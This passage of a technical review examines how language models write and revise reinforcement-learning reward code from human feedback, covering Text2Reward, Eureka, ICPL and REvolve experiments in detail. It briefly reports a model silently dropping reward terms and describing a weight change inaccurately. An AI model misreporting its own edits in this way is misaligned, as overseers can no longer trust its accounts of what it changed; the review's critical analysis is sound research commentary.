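where *z* is the height of the ant's torso, *v* is the torso's velocity and the *a*ᵢ are the torques at its joints. The ant does best by getting its torso close to the ground and then keeping still with little effort. No term depends on orientation. The ambiguity in the sentence has passed straight into the code, and the shape of the ant's body and the accidents of training will determine how it ends up. The learning curve is no help, because it can look healthy either way.

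After watching the result, the user commented that "the Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up". The model rewrote the reward, and under the next policy the Ant lay the way the user wanted.

The comment isn't very clear. Taken literally, an ant with its top down also has its bottom up. But the ant can lie in only two positions, so rejecting the current one is enough, provided the model is told which one that is. The user can include this when describing the video.

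The feedback resolved an ambiguity here, because the comment gave the model information about the user's wishes that it couldn't have found in the instruction. This is about as easy as such cases get, since the difference is obvious in a video and one sentence settles it. The experiment doesn't show how the loop would handle an instruction that left five things open, some of them hard to see.

It is also a single example, and Xie and colleagues report no success rate or repeat runs for the revised reward. They do report that ants trained without any feedback lay down successfully in 98% of 100 rollouts. They judged success from video and probably didn't require a particular orientation, since the instruction doesn't mention one. If so, a policy can score 98% on the instruction as written and still not do what the person who wrote it wanted.

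### A robot that wouldn't let go

The second experiment used a task with a clear goal. A robot arm has to pick up cube A and place it on cube B, and the instruction defines the task as finished when A rests stably on B and the gripper has let go. Xie and colleagues chose this task, Stack Cube, because rewards written in a single attempt didn't solve it reliably. They sampled three reward functions from each version of the prompt and gave two rounds of feedback.

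Feedback raised the success rate with few-shot rewards from zero to nearly 100% and made training faster. It helped the zero-shot rewards much less. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the starting code. In other tasks, they found that few-shot code tended to divide the work into stages with conditions (approach the cube, then grasp it, then lift it), whereas zero-shot code added all the bonuses together. That may be why the few-shot rewards were easier to repair, because a comment about one step is easier to act on if the code handles that step separately.

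Text2Reward includes one full exchange that shows the effect of the comments. The original code gave 5 points per step when cube A was in place on top of cube B, still and released. Otherwise it gave up to 1 point for having the gripper near cube A, 1 for holding it, and up to 1 for bringing the held cube close to its target. A robot that held the cube in place received about 3 points per step. Releasing it would have raised this to 5, but the code gave no smaller bonus for starting to open the gripper, and letting go before the cube had settled would have cut the reward to about 1. The trained robot stacked the cube and kept hold of it.

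The user's first comment was "The robot should release cube A after stacking it onto cube B". The instruction and the code both required this already, so the comment gave the model information about where the robot had got stuck, not about what the user wanted. The revised code gave about 5 points per step for holding the cube in place and 10 for releasing it, so the gain from letting go rose to about 5 points, up from about 2.

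The new policy sometimes succeeded. The user reported this and added, "Please write denser reward to complete the task more stably." (A dense reward has many shaping bonuses.) The model's second revision includes a 3-point bonus for letting go of the cube, but its code runs only while the gripper is holding the cube, so the robot can never receive it. The revision also rewards an empty gripper for moving towards the space above cube B, which doesn't obviously help it to pick up cube A. A user who sees only videos and learning curves can't notice either problem.

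The published success rates are averages over the samples, so they don't show how well this function worked. If it was one of the few-shot functions, it must have worked fairly well despite its faults, and the unreachable bonus would be a harmless leftover.

The experiment also had no comparison in which the model revised its code without the user's comments, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from them. Wang and colleagues found with the key-and-door task that generated rewards for a single task can vary enormously, so another attempt might sometimes succeed by luck. Luck probably doesn't explain most of the few-shot result, because the first revision in the printed exchange changed exactly the step the user had named. But three samples are too few to estimate how much the comments helped.

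In the ant experiment, someone had to say which way up the ant should be. A fitness function that checked only whether it was lying down would have missed the user's complaint. In Stack Cube, by contrast, the simulator could already measure success, and a log showing that the gripper never opened would have located the fault. The user helped with debugging there, but a program might have done the same.

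### Whether non-experts can give this feedback

Xie and colleagues present the loop as a way for general users "devoid of expertise in programming or RL" to improve a reward without an expert's help. Their experiments don't test this, because the authors gave the feedback themselves. With the code hidden, they saw only the video and the learning curve, as a general user would, but they still knew how the prompts worked and what sort of code to expect.

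The comment about a denser reward, for example, comes from someone who knows that agents struggle to learn from sparse rewards. A user without that background, watching the same videos, might have written only that the robot sometimes fails, which gives the model much less information. But almost anyone could have written that the robot should let go of the cube, or that the ant was upside down. So the claim is plausible for mistakes that are visible in a video and have an obvious remedy, but much less plausible for a policy that works half the time for no visible reason.

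The method also depends on other expert work, which a general user with a new task and a new robot would not start with. Someone has to write the Python summary of the environment. Feedback worked best with the few-shot prompt, which needs expert-written rewards for similar tasks. For the robot-arm tasks, Xie and colleagues tuned the training settings until the expert-written reward performed as well as possible, then kept those settings for the generated rewards.

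Text2Reward used a March 2023 version of GPT-4. Current models are far better at writing code, and would presumably make fewer mistakes like the unreachable bonus and need less help from examples. A better model might also infer more from a vague comment, but it can't respond to a problem that the user didn't notice or didn't mention.

In the later *ROSETTA*, Srivastava, Wang and colleagues did use outsiders, hiring people through the freelance marketplace Upwork to watch a simulated robot arm and write down what they wanted it to do differently. Their system, also called ROSETTA, identifies what a comment refers to, plans the reward in stages, and then writes code. The annotators were more satisfied with the new behaviour after 86% of their 116 comments.

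The ROSETTA paper compares its system with others, including Text2Reward. Text2Reward did about as well as ROSETTA when a comment asked for better performance of the same task, and clearly worse when the comment changed the task, for example by asking for a different stacking order. The comparison gave Text2Reward only one round, although its designers meant it to have several. The result is still some evidence that people outside a research team can write corrections Text2Reward can use.

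The researchers gave these annotators some coaching, though. They told them to tolerate some jitter and not to ask for several things at once. For tasks in which the policy controlled the arm's movements directly, they also told them not to ask the robot to let go of an object, because this is hard to learn. The first comment in Stack Cube was such a request. A user without coaching wouldn't know which requests to avoid.

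Urcelay et al. (2026), in *From Words to Rewards*, also collected written feedback from human participants and got good results with fewer interactions than the methods they compared against. However, they used the feedback to train a separate reward model, so their study doesn't show how well it works for revising code.

Comments can be as ambiguous as instructions. One annotator in the study by Srivastava and colleagues asked the robot to push a ball on the table next to a bin. The policies with high success rates picked the ball up and put it down next to the bin. The annotator preferred a policy that pushed the ball gently but never got it there, because they cared more about the pushing than the position. Their comment hadn't made that clear. Across the study, annotators chose the policy with the highest measured success rate only 66% of the time. Text2Reward has no step for asking what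 a comment means, so if the model misreads one, the user finds out from the next video.

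## Written criticism and human starting points in Eureka

In Text2Reward, a revision starts with a person watching a video. Eureka normally revises its rewards from training statistics instead, but Ma and colleagues also tried two ways of involving a person. The person can supply the first reward function, or replace the statistics with written comments on the trained behaviour.

### Automatic Eureka

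Eureka gives GPT-4 the task description and the part of the environment's source code that computes the agent's observations. The model writes 16 candidate reward functions. Eureka trains a policy on each candidate whose code runs, scores the policies with the task's fitness function and keeps the best candidate. The model then receives that candidate and a summary of its training, and writes 16 new versions. A full search has five iterations, so it can try up to 80 reward functions. Ma and colleagues ran five searches for every task.

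Eureka writes 16 candidate reward functions at once, which protects against broken code. In every environment, at least one candidate from the first iteration ran. Revision also helps, as two iterations of 16 candidates gave better rewards than a single batch of 32.

Ma and colleagues call the training summary reward reflection. The prompt tells the model to write code that returns each component of the reward separately as well as the total, so Eureka can record every component at intervals during training. The reflection lists these values with their maximum, mean and minimum, next to the fitness score and the length of the episodes. It also includes some rules for reading them:

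- If success stays near zero, rewrite the whole function.
- If a component hardly changes, the agent can't optimise it as written, so rescale it, rewrite it or drop it.
- If one component is much larger than the others, rescale it.

When Ma and colleagues reduced the reflection to fitness scores alone, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%, with the largest drops on the more complicated robots. The prompts in *RF-Agent* still use much of Eureka's wording.

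In one published example, a humanoid robot has to run as fast as possible. The reward was e^speed + e^height, where height is the height of the torso. The reflection showed the speed term climbing from about 1 to 204 while the height term stayed between 3.0 and 3.3. The model then changed the terms to e^(speed/5) and e^(height/10) and added a penalty for effort. For a robot with a speed of 5 and a torso height of 1.2, this brings the two terms much closer together, reducing the speed term from about 148 to 2.7 and the height term from 3.3 to 1.1. The fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

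The change helped, but the diagnosis given by the rule behind it was probably wrong. A height term of 3.3 corresponds to a torso height of about 1.2, and the robot was already near that height at the first recorded point. So the term was probably flat because the robot was upright from the start, not because the agent couldn't learn to stay upright. The statistics also wouldn't reveal an odd gait, since a robot that jumps forward can produce the same speed and height values as one that runs.

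Eureka's rewards beat the expert-written ones on 83% of the 29 tasks, and the average improvement across all tasks was 52%. This average caps each task's score so that a few very large gains don't dominate it. Eureka used the same fitness function to select candidate rewards and to measure these results.

On the nine tasks where Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with the experts' step by step, the correlations were mostly weak and occasionally negative. For the task "To open the cabinet door", one of Eureka's rewards had a correlation of −0.30 with the expert's. Eureka's reward scored about 12 for fitness, on a scale where the expert's reward scores 1 and training directly on the fitness function scores 0. Two rewards for the same short description can therefore differ in which moments of a rollout they score highly, and the fitness score was used to judge which reward was better.

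### Starting from a human-written reward

The first human mode needs almost no change to the system. A human-written reward function replaces the model's first proposal, Eureka trains on it and produces a reflection, and the search continues as usual. The researchers only had to tidy the human code and make it return the reward components separately.

The Eureka paper tested human starting points on several tasks for a pair of simulated hands, choosing some where the human reward had beaten automatic Eureka and some where it had done worse. On all of them, Eureka with a human starting point did better than both the human reward and Eureka on its own, even when the human reward was poor.

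In the task CatchUnderarm, two hands with their palms facing up have to pass an object from one to the other. With *d* for the object's distance from its target position and *θ* for the angle between its current and target orientations, the human reward was

*R* = exp(−10*d* − 0.2*θ*)

and the best reward after one step of revision was

*R* = exp(−12.5*d* − 0.1*θ*).

The success rate rose from 0.33 to 0.64. The reflection on the human reward had shown that the distance fell by about half during training while the angle stayed near 2.2 radians. That is the average angle between two random orientations, so the hands had apparently learned nothing about turning the object. The new reward halves the weight on the angle and raises the weight on distance by a quarter, although the model described the change as making the reward more sensitive to rotation.

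The fitness function for this task checks only whether the object is within 0.03 of its target position, so giving orientation less weight isn't penalized. The task description doesn't mention orientation either. Only the human-written reward included it, and Eureka's revision weakened that term. If the designer wanted the object to arrive the right way round, the revision lost something that the success rate doesn't measure. It's also possible that the term was left over from a related task and nobody cared about it. A short question to the designer would have settled whether orientation mattered.

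The improvement was even larger in a task where a robot holds a kettle in one hand and a bucket in the other and has to pour. The human reward subtracted the distances between the fingers and the two handles, and added a bonus of up to 0.5 for bringing the spout to the bucket, but only once both hands were close enough to their handles. During training the left hand mostly stayed a little too far away, so the robot rarely received the bonus. The model kept all three components, raised the maximum bonus to 5 and made the finger distances matter much less. Success rose from 0.11 to 0.91.

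Both revisions keep the human designer's variables and change only how the reward combines them. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables matter, because that is mostly common sense, but are worse at turning them into a reward, because that takes experience with reinforcement learning.

The hypothesis is plausible, but the experiment isn't a clean test of it. In each iteration, Eureka trains on up to 16 variations and keeps the one with the highest fitness score, which is also the measure used to compare it with the human reward. A designer who could train on 16 variations of the kettle reward might well have found a larger bonus too. However, the researchers used training settings that suited the human rewards, which should have favored them.

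*PCGRLLM* (2025), which has language models write rewards for agents that generate game levels, found nearly the opposite. Human-written rewards did better in two scenarios with several conditional goals, where the designer has to balance many terms, while the models' rewards did better in two that mostly involved spatial constraints. The paper recommends that models write the first draft and people tune it. Four game scenarios and a handful of two-handed robot tasks are too different to show which division of labour is better in general. But a reliable score makes tuning the easiest part of the job to automate, so Eureka's results may be due more to its fitness functions than to any weakness in human designers.

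### Four comments on a running humanoid

The second human mode uses no fitness function. The model writes one reward function per round instead of 16, and a person's written comment replaces the reflection. Ma and colleagues designed this mode for goals that are hard to express as a formula, such as a natural running gait. They wrote the comments themselves, in language as colloquial as possible, so that the comments wouldn't require expertise.

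Eureka tested written criticism on a humanoid with the description "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible". In explaining its first reward, the model interpreted "run" as moving forward. The code rewarded forward speed, penalized effort and joints at their limits, and applied a fixed penalty if the torso tilted too far. None of this distinguishes running from any other fast way of moving forward, and the robot learned to travel in squat jumps.

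The person's first comment described the squat jump and asked for behaviour that resembled running. The model added a bonus for alternating the legs, a penalty for having both feet off the ground and a bonus for an upright torso. The penalty is an odd choice, because both feet leave the ground in ordinary running. The next robot alternated its legs but kept its torso very low, which the person called a "duck walk". The torso bonus depended on the torso's angle and not its height, so a robot could squat with a straight back and still receive the full bonus.

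The second comment pointed out the low torso and asked for upright running. The model doubled the bonus for an upright torso and added another for torso height. It also set the reward for a step to −1, before adding the height bonus, whenever the torso was below a height of 1, so the robot could no longer earn reward by moving fast in a crouch. The robot then hopped forward on one foot, which keeps the torso high.

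The third comment described the hopping and asked again for upright running. The model added a penalty for using the legs unequally and another −1 rule, this time for fast rotation of the body. It also dropped both torso-height terms without mentioning it.

The fourth comment is about the reward function's code rather than a gait. In it, the person points out that the new function no longer has the penalty for a low torso and asks, "could you just add it back in?" The model restored the penalty but not the height bonus, which the person hadn't mentioned.

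The table lists the terms as the code's comments describe them.

| Reward term | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed, minus effort and joint-limit costs | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Penalty for falling | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Bonus for alternating legs | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Penalty for both feet off the ground | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
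| Bonus for upright torso | – | yes | doubled | doubled | doubled |
| Penalty for low torso | – | – | yes | – | yes |
| Bonus for torso height | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Penalty for unequal leg use | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| Penalty for fast rotation | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| Gait, according to the next comment | squat jump | duck walk | hopping on one foot | not described | final version |

Each comment described one unwanted gait, and the model wrote reward terms to discourage it. Many other unwanted gaits still scored well under the new total, and training produced one of them. The effect of each term on the next gait is unclear because some of the leg and foot terms don't measure what their comments describe. Each round also had only one training run, so some of the changes may have been luck.

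The comments contain little new information about what the person wanted. Most people would say that a squat jump isn't running, so the first comment mainly reported that the robot hadn't done what the description already said. The second added "upright", which "run" arguably implies. The third repeated the second comment's request, and the fourth was about the code.

A clarifying question before the first round might therefore have saved one or two rounds by establishing that the robot should run upright like a person. It wouldn't necessarily have saved the others, because the model already had a request for upright running when it wrote the reward that led to hopping. By then the difficulty was writing code that would produce the gait, which required feedback on what the robot had done.

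The person also never said how much speed they would give up for a better gait, so the weights in the code determined that. Doubling the bonus for an upright torso, for example, changed how much speed the robot could lose to improve its posture and still earn a higher total reward, but the person had no reason to notice.

The fourth comment also weakens the claim that this kind of feedback requires no expertise. Its writer had to read the reward function, or at least the model's summary of it, and remember what the previous version contained. Text2Reward's users don't see any code, so they could have noticed the missing penalty only if the duck walk came back. Spotting a missing item in a commented list is easier than programming, but it is a different task from describing what a robot does in a video.

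The missing penalty shows that rewriting the whole function each time also risks losing a correction from an earlier round. Automatic Eureka keeps only the latest reward and its reflection in the prompt, and relies on the fitness score to reject a version that has lost something important. With one candidate and no score, the person has to notice the loss. In this dialogue the model evidently still had the earlier messages in its prompt, because it restored the penalty with the same threshold and mentioned the duck walk. If the prompt had contained only the latest exchange, the person would probably have had to explain the penalty again.

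### Twenty viewers and two videos

To find out whether other people liked the result, Ma and colleagues showed two videos in random order to 20 graduate and undergraduate students. The students were not involved in the project and varied in their familiarity with reinforcement learning. One video showed the robot trained on the final reward from the dialogue, and the other showed it trained on automatic Eureka's best reward for the same task.

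| Version | Forward speed | Viewers who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic Eureka | 7.53 | 5 of 20 |
| Eureka with written comments | 5.58 | 15 of 20 |

These figures come from the first version of the paper, in which Ma and colleagues say the comments made the robot slower but more stable. Three quarters of the 20 students who viewed the robots preferred one that was 26% slower. If they had been choosing at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such viewers who would prefer the slower robot is about 51% to 91%, so "a large majority" is accurate for these 20 students but may not be for people in general.

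The result shows that the fitness function, which ignores gait, left out something people care about. The automatic version scored clearly higher, so someone who saw only the scores would have picked the robot that most viewers liked less. The task description, read literally, has the same problem, because "as fast as possible" doesn't allow giving up any speed for a better gait.

It is less clear that the viewers understood the description differently from automatic Eureka. They said which video they preferred, and nothing in the published account suggests that they saw the description or judged which robot followed it better. A viewer could accept that the faster robot had followed the description exactly and still prefer to watch the other one. The fitness function might be right for someone who wants to race the robot. The study shows that most of these students shared the researchers'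 taste in gaits, but not that the comments uncovered what the description meant.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of the dialogue from the effect of mentioning gait. Automatic Eureka never received a description such as "run upright with a natural gait", and its selection step would have favoured speed even if it had. A more informative experiment would have included a robot trained from that longer description without comments. If viewers liked that robot as much as the one trained with feedback, one extra sentence at the start could replace four rounds of feedback. The hopping example suggests that the extra sentence might not be enough, but that is a guess from a single training run.

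The main limitation is that the evidence comes from one task, one dialogue and one pair of videos. More viewers would make the 15-to-5 split more precise, but wouldn't show whether another person would reach a good gait in four comments, or whether the same comments would work again with a new sample of code. Running is also a favourable case, since nearly everyone knows what it looks like and can spot a squat jump. Ma and colleagues describe the final gait as safer and more stable, but they judged this by watching it and don't report a count of falls.

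Their comments were probably clearer than those of typical users, too. *QuickLAP* (2025) describes a system that learns rewards from physical corrections combined with language. Participants in its user study often gave inconsistent or underspecified feedback, and some gave contradictory inputs. By contrast, each of the four comments on the humanoid names one problem and asks for a change to the reward function.

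Written comments can replace a fitness function, and later systems have tried other substitutes. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* proposes a framework that needs no evaluation signal in advance. Hazra and Sygkounas (2025) use human comparisons as the fitness function in *REvolve*.

A model that can interpret video could write the comments instead, as Ma and colleagues suggested. *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025) does this for simulated bodies that move with muscles. It compares the method with a version of Eureka that gets text summaries of the rollouts and with another system that gets four still frames instead of the whole video. A model given video of the humanoid could probably recognise that a squat jump isn't a run, because that is common knowledge. But a particular person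 would have to tell it how much speed they would give up for a steadier gait.

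## Choosing between videos instead of writing criticism

The person who corrected Eureka's running humanoid had to describe each bad gait in words. A preference comparison is simpler because the person only has to watch two rollouts and say which is better, or watch several and pick the best or worst. They don't have to name the fault or have any idea what caused it.

Researchers trained robots this way years before language models could write reward code. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices between pairs of clips, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Although a backflip is easy to recognise, it is hard to specify. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, and the robot trained on it flipped much less elegantly.

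In that system, described more formally in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the reward function is learned from the choices. Methods of this kind usually assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. If two rollouts have total rewards *R*₁ and *R*₂, the person prefers the first with probability

P = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

If two videos have equal total learned reward, the predicted chance that the person chooses either one is 50%. If one video's total is higher by 2, the predicted chance that the person chooses it is 88%. Training adjusts the learned reward so that the person's recorded choices become likely under these predictions.

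A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, so a system that starts with no knowledge of the task needs a lot of them. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ICPL*, cite a figure of more than 10,000 comparisons for learning to press a button. (They are a different group from the Yu and colleagues who built Language to Rewards.)

A choice also leaves out the user's reason. Suppose one simulated ant lies on its belly with its legs spread and another lies on its back with its legs folded. If the user chooses the first, the system can't determine whether the reason was the ant's orientation or its legs. And if every ant on the screen is on its back, the user can't ask for one on its belly by choosing a video, but could do so in a short comment.

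### How ICPL works

ICPL stands for in-context preference learning. It has a language model write the reward code and uses a person's choices to guide the revisions, with no fitness function. A run goes as follows:

1. The model reads the task description and the environment's code and writes six reward functions. If any of them don't run, it writes replacements.
2. The system trains a policy on each reward function and makes a video of the result.
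3. The person picks the best video, then the worst of the other five.
4. The model receives the code of both reward functions, with a record of how each component's value changed during training. It also receives the training records of the best functions from earlier rounds, and a second model's account of how each of those differed from the one before.
5. The model writes six new reward functions, and the next round begins.

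After five rounds, the person picks an overall favourite from the five winners.

The prompt labels one function as the good example and the other as the bad one, and tells the model to modify the good one. It also repeats some of Eureka's advice about components that never change or are far too large. The prompt gives no reason for the person's choice, and the model doesn't see the videos, so it has to use the code and the numbers to guess what the person liked.

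In one published run on the humanoid running task, a program made the choices and the model mostly adjusted weights. It raised the weight on speed from 0.5 to 0.8 over four rounds and added a term for upright posture in the fifth. The fitness score of the best policy rose from 5.80 to 8.23.

### Counting the comparisons

To compare ICPL with older methods, Yu, Tan and colleagues convert the picks into comparisons between pairs. Let *K* be the number of videos in a round and *N* the number of rounds. Finding the best of *K* videos takes *K* − 1 comparisons, because the person can keep a current favourite and compare it with each of the others. Finding the worst of the remaining *K* − 1 takes *K* − 2. A round therefore takes 2*K* − 3 comparisons, and the final choice among *N* winners takes *N* − 1, so the total is

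*Q* = *N*(2*K* − 3) + (*N* − 1) = 2*N*(*K* − 1) − 1

With six videos and five rounds, this is 45 + 4 = 49.

The model learns less from these comparisons than you might expect from their number. It writes no new code after the fifth round, so it receives feedback only four times. Each choice of best and worst has 6 × 5 = 30 possible outcomes, so it carries at most log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits, or just under 20 bits over a whole run.

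Picking the worst video may not be worth the effort. Yu, Tan and colleagues tested two versions of ICPL that had no history from earlier rounds, one with the bad example and one without. On the seven harder tasks, the version without it scored higher on four and lower on three. Scores varied too much between runs to show whether the bad example helps, but if it doesn't, leaving it out would reduce the count from 49 to 29.

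### Choices made by a program

In the first experiments, a program made the choices instead of people. In nine standard simulated tasks, it picked the policy with the highest fitness score as the best and the one with the lowest as the worst. The language model never received the scores. Yu, Tan and colleagues compared ICPL with three older methods that learn a reward from scratch (PrefPPO, PEBBLE and SURF), giving them up to 49 or up to 15,000 comparisons. They also ran a control called OpenLoop, in which the model writes 30 reward functions with no feedback, and a version of Eureka that writes six working functions per round.

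The table covers the five tasks they later used with people. Each figure is the highest score from five runs, and the columns for older methods show whichever of the three did best. For the quadcopter, a small drone that has to hover at a target, the score is minus its distance from the target, so values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Older methods, 49 comparisons | Older methods, 15,000 comparisons | OpenLoop | ICPL | Eureka |
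|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −1.07 | −0.23 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.023 |
| Ant | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 10.86 |
| Humanoid | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 9.06 |
| ShadowHand | 0.26 | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 11.53 |
| AllegroHand | 0.20 | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 25.25 |

Yu, Tan and colleagues conclude that ICPL cuts the number of comparisons at least thirtyfold. The figures support this, but most of the advantage doesn't come from the preferences. OpenLoop uses no preferences, yet on all seven of the harder tasks it beats the older methods, which use 15,000 comparisons. The language model has a task description and general knowledge of running and grasping, which the older methods lack.

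The difference between OpenLoop and ICPL shows how much the preferences contribute. It is 40% for ShadowHand, where a robot hand turns an object to a target orientation, and 29% for the ant. It is only 11% for the humanoid and 5% for AllegroHand, a second robot hand with the same task.

ICPL did about as well as Eureka, which gives the model fitness scores. So telling the model which reward function was preferred may be nearly as useful as giving it the scores.

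### Five volunteers on standard tasks

Unlike the program in those experiments, people make mistakes. Yu, Tan and colleagues recruited seven students with no experience of the tasks and assigned five of them to the tasks in the table above. The volunteers saw only the task description and the videos. Each task had five runs, but it is unclear from the paper whether one volunteer did all five.

The table again gives the highest score from five runs, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

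| Task | OpenLoop | ICPL, program choosing | ICPL, person choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 (0.32) | −0.020 (0.09) | −0.018 (0.29) |
| Ant | 9.35 (2.35) | 12.04 (1.69) | 11.14 (0.37) |
| Humanoid | 8.31 (1.63) | 9.23 (0.93) | 8.39 (0.53) |
| ShadowHand | 9.48 (2.44) | 13.23 (1.88) | 10.74 (0.92) |
| AllegroHand | 23.88 (7.91) | 25.03 (3.72) | 24.13 (6.52) |

The volunteers' results are higher than OpenLoop's in every row, but Yu, Tan and colleagues count an improvement in only three of the five tasks. They presumably leave out the humanoid and AllegroHand, where the gain is about 1%.

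Best-of-five scores are a poor basis for comparison when runs vary this much, but the standard deviations limit what the averages could be. The highest of five numbers must be between about 0.45 and two standard deviations above their mean. For the ant, runs with a person choosing therefore averaged at least 10.4, and OpenLoop runs at most 8.3. For ShadowHand, the limits are 8.9 and 8.4. The volunteers' runs were therefore better on average in at least two tasks. The ranges overlap for the other three, including the quadcopter, so the published figures don't show which average was higher.

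Even in those two tasks, the volunteers' choices may not explain the whole gain. The runs with volunteers used GPT-4o, while the OpenLoop figures are identical to those from the earlier experiments, which used an older version of GPT-4, so a better model might explain part of it. Another difference favours OpenLoop, because its score is the best of 30 reward functions according to the fitness function, while a volunteer's run counts only the policies the volunteer picked. Someone without a fitness function would have to watch all 30 OpenLoop videos and judge them correctly to get the same result.

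One humanoid run shows the kind of mistake people make. The six policies in the first round had fitness scores of 0.59, 2.74, 4.52, 0.19, 2.52 and 5.94, which the volunteer couldn't see. The volunteer ruled out two robots for mostly spinning around and two more for being slow, which left the two fastest. The volunteer was judging speed by how soon a robot left the picture, and because these two ran in slightly different directions, the slower one looked faster.

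The volunteer chose the second-best policy again in the fourth round. The chosen policies scored 4.52, 6.07, 6.81, 6.36 and 6.98 over the five rounds, so the run still improved. Confusing the two best candidates does little harm if the person reliably rejects the bad ones.

### Jumping like a human

The other two volunteers worked on a task with no fitness function, "to make humanoid jump like a real human". The most common solution was a "leg-lift jump", in which the robot raised one leg, pushed off with the other, then lowered the raised leg to stay in the air longer. The robot got off the ground, but people don't normally jump that way.

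A fitness function that measured height would probably have picked the leg-lift jump. In one run, the volunteer rejected that jump in the first round and chose a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs, although it never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot bent both legs and lowered its upper body before taking off.

Yu, Tan and colleagues then showed 20 other people this kind of result next to one from OpenLoop, and 17 preferred the ICPL robot (85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 97%). This comparison is fairer than the one for the standard tasks because a person also picked the OpenLoop video, from the results of 180 reward functions. Having a person choose the final video therefore doesn't fully explain ICPL's advantage. But as with Eureka's running humanoid, the viewers judged a single pair of videos. Yu, Tan and colleagues describe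 the printed run as one that succeeded, but don't report how many failed.

The first five versions of the reward code from that run all have the same four terms: one for upward movement, one against sideways movement, one against force on the feet and one for the leg joints. No term distinguishes a two-legged jump from a one-legged one. The joint term is supposed to encourage proper use of the legs, but in the fifth version it is largest when the knees and ankles are close to their neutral position, which should discourage bending. Between rounds, the model mainly changed how sensitive each term was.

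The reward code therefore doesn't seem to require the two-legged jump that the volunteer wanted. The volunteer kept choosing policies that happened to jump that way, and the model kept adjusting the code that had produced them. This may be enough for someone who only needs the trained robot, but anyone who reuses the reward function, perhaps on a different robot, can't be sure of getting the same jump.

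It makes sense that choices helped more here than on the standard tasks. A person can tell whether a jump looks human, which no available measurement captures. When the goal is to run as fast as possible, the fitness function measures speed more accurately than a person can by eye, so the person can at best match the program.

### REvolve: choices as a fitness score

ICPL keeps only the best and worst of each round. In REvolve, Hazra and Sygkounas turn people's choices into a score for every policy and use these scores to run an evolutionary search. They tested the method on driving a simulated car, making a humanoid run and opening a door with a robot hand.

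REvolve starts with 16 reward functions written by GPT-4 and divides them into groups. GPT-4 then makes each new function by changing one component of an existing function or combining components from two, and REvolve is more likely to use functions with higher scores. A new function stays in the population if its score is at least the average of its group. Each of the seven generations adds at most 16 functions. A good function that loses a few comparisons can therefore survive, while Eureka would discard it.

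The scores come from the Elo system used to rank chess players. People watch pairs of videos, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and pick the better one or call a tie. Every policy starts at 1500. If policies A and B have scores σ_A and σ_B, the expected result for A is

*E*_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A)/400))

and A's score then changes by 32 × (result − *E*_A), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A win against an equal adds 16 points. A policy at 1500 that beats one at 1700 gains about 24.

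Ten people each judged 20 pairs per generation, making 1,400 comparisons over seven generations. ICPL needs only 49, though here no single person has to make all the comparisons. Hazra and Sygkounas also compare policies across generations and update all the scores, so old choices stay useful. The Gran Turismo system of Ma, Subramanian and colleagues uses stored preferences to filter new reward functions before training, keeping only those that agree best with them.

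REvolve also asks people to tick boxes for what was good and what needs work, which provides some of the diagnosis missing from a choice between videos. In one example, the ticked boxes showed approval of the car's lane keeping and speed but not its steering. The model then rewrote the steering term to penalize small corrections less and large swings more. However, people can only tick problems that the researchers thought to list.

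Hazra and Sygkounas ran both REvolve and Eureka with human feedback and with an automatic fitness function. A new group of people then compared the best policies from each method.

| Elo score | Driving | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
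| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Human feedback helped both methods in all three tasks. It raised REvolve's score by 46 to 72 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 57% to 60% of direct comparisons. The true share could be higher, because Elo scores need many comparisons to move far from 1500. A human driver scored 1586, only slightly above REvolve's best car.

More surprisingly, the versions with human feedback also did better on the hand-written fitness functions, which the automatic versions were designed to maximise. The best humanoid reward from REvolve with human feedback gave an average speed of 5.67, compared with 4.71 for the automatic version. For driving, the scores were 0.84 and 0.81. Hazra and Sygkounas suggest that the automatic feedback was too sparse for some tasks, since a speed measurement doesn't show what needs fixing. That is plausible, but training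 took so much computation that they ran each method with only two random seeds, so luck could also explain much of the difference.

The experiments provide less evidence about ambiguity because the prompts already specified much of the goal. The driving prompt gave a target speed of 9.0 to 10.5 metres per second and asked for smooth driving close to the centre of the road. The humanoid prompt asked for "more human like" movement. People may have been helping the model meet these requirements more than telling it about new ones.

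### Ranking gaits without retraining

Users of ICPL and REvolve have to wait for new policies to train before they can choose again. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025) avoid this wait by training a single policy once, in advance. The policy controls a four-legged robot and can follow many reward functions, each described by five numbers: a speed, a body tilt and three values that select a trot, a pace or a bound.

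When a user asks for a "happy" walk, GPT-4 proposes several sets of numbers that produce different gaits, such as trots and bounds at different speeds. The robot performs them and the user ranks the results. The system then uses the Bradley–Terry model to find the five numbers that best fit the ranking, and the robot can use them immediately. This works because the reward has a fixed mathematical form, so the method doesn't write reward code the way Eureka does.

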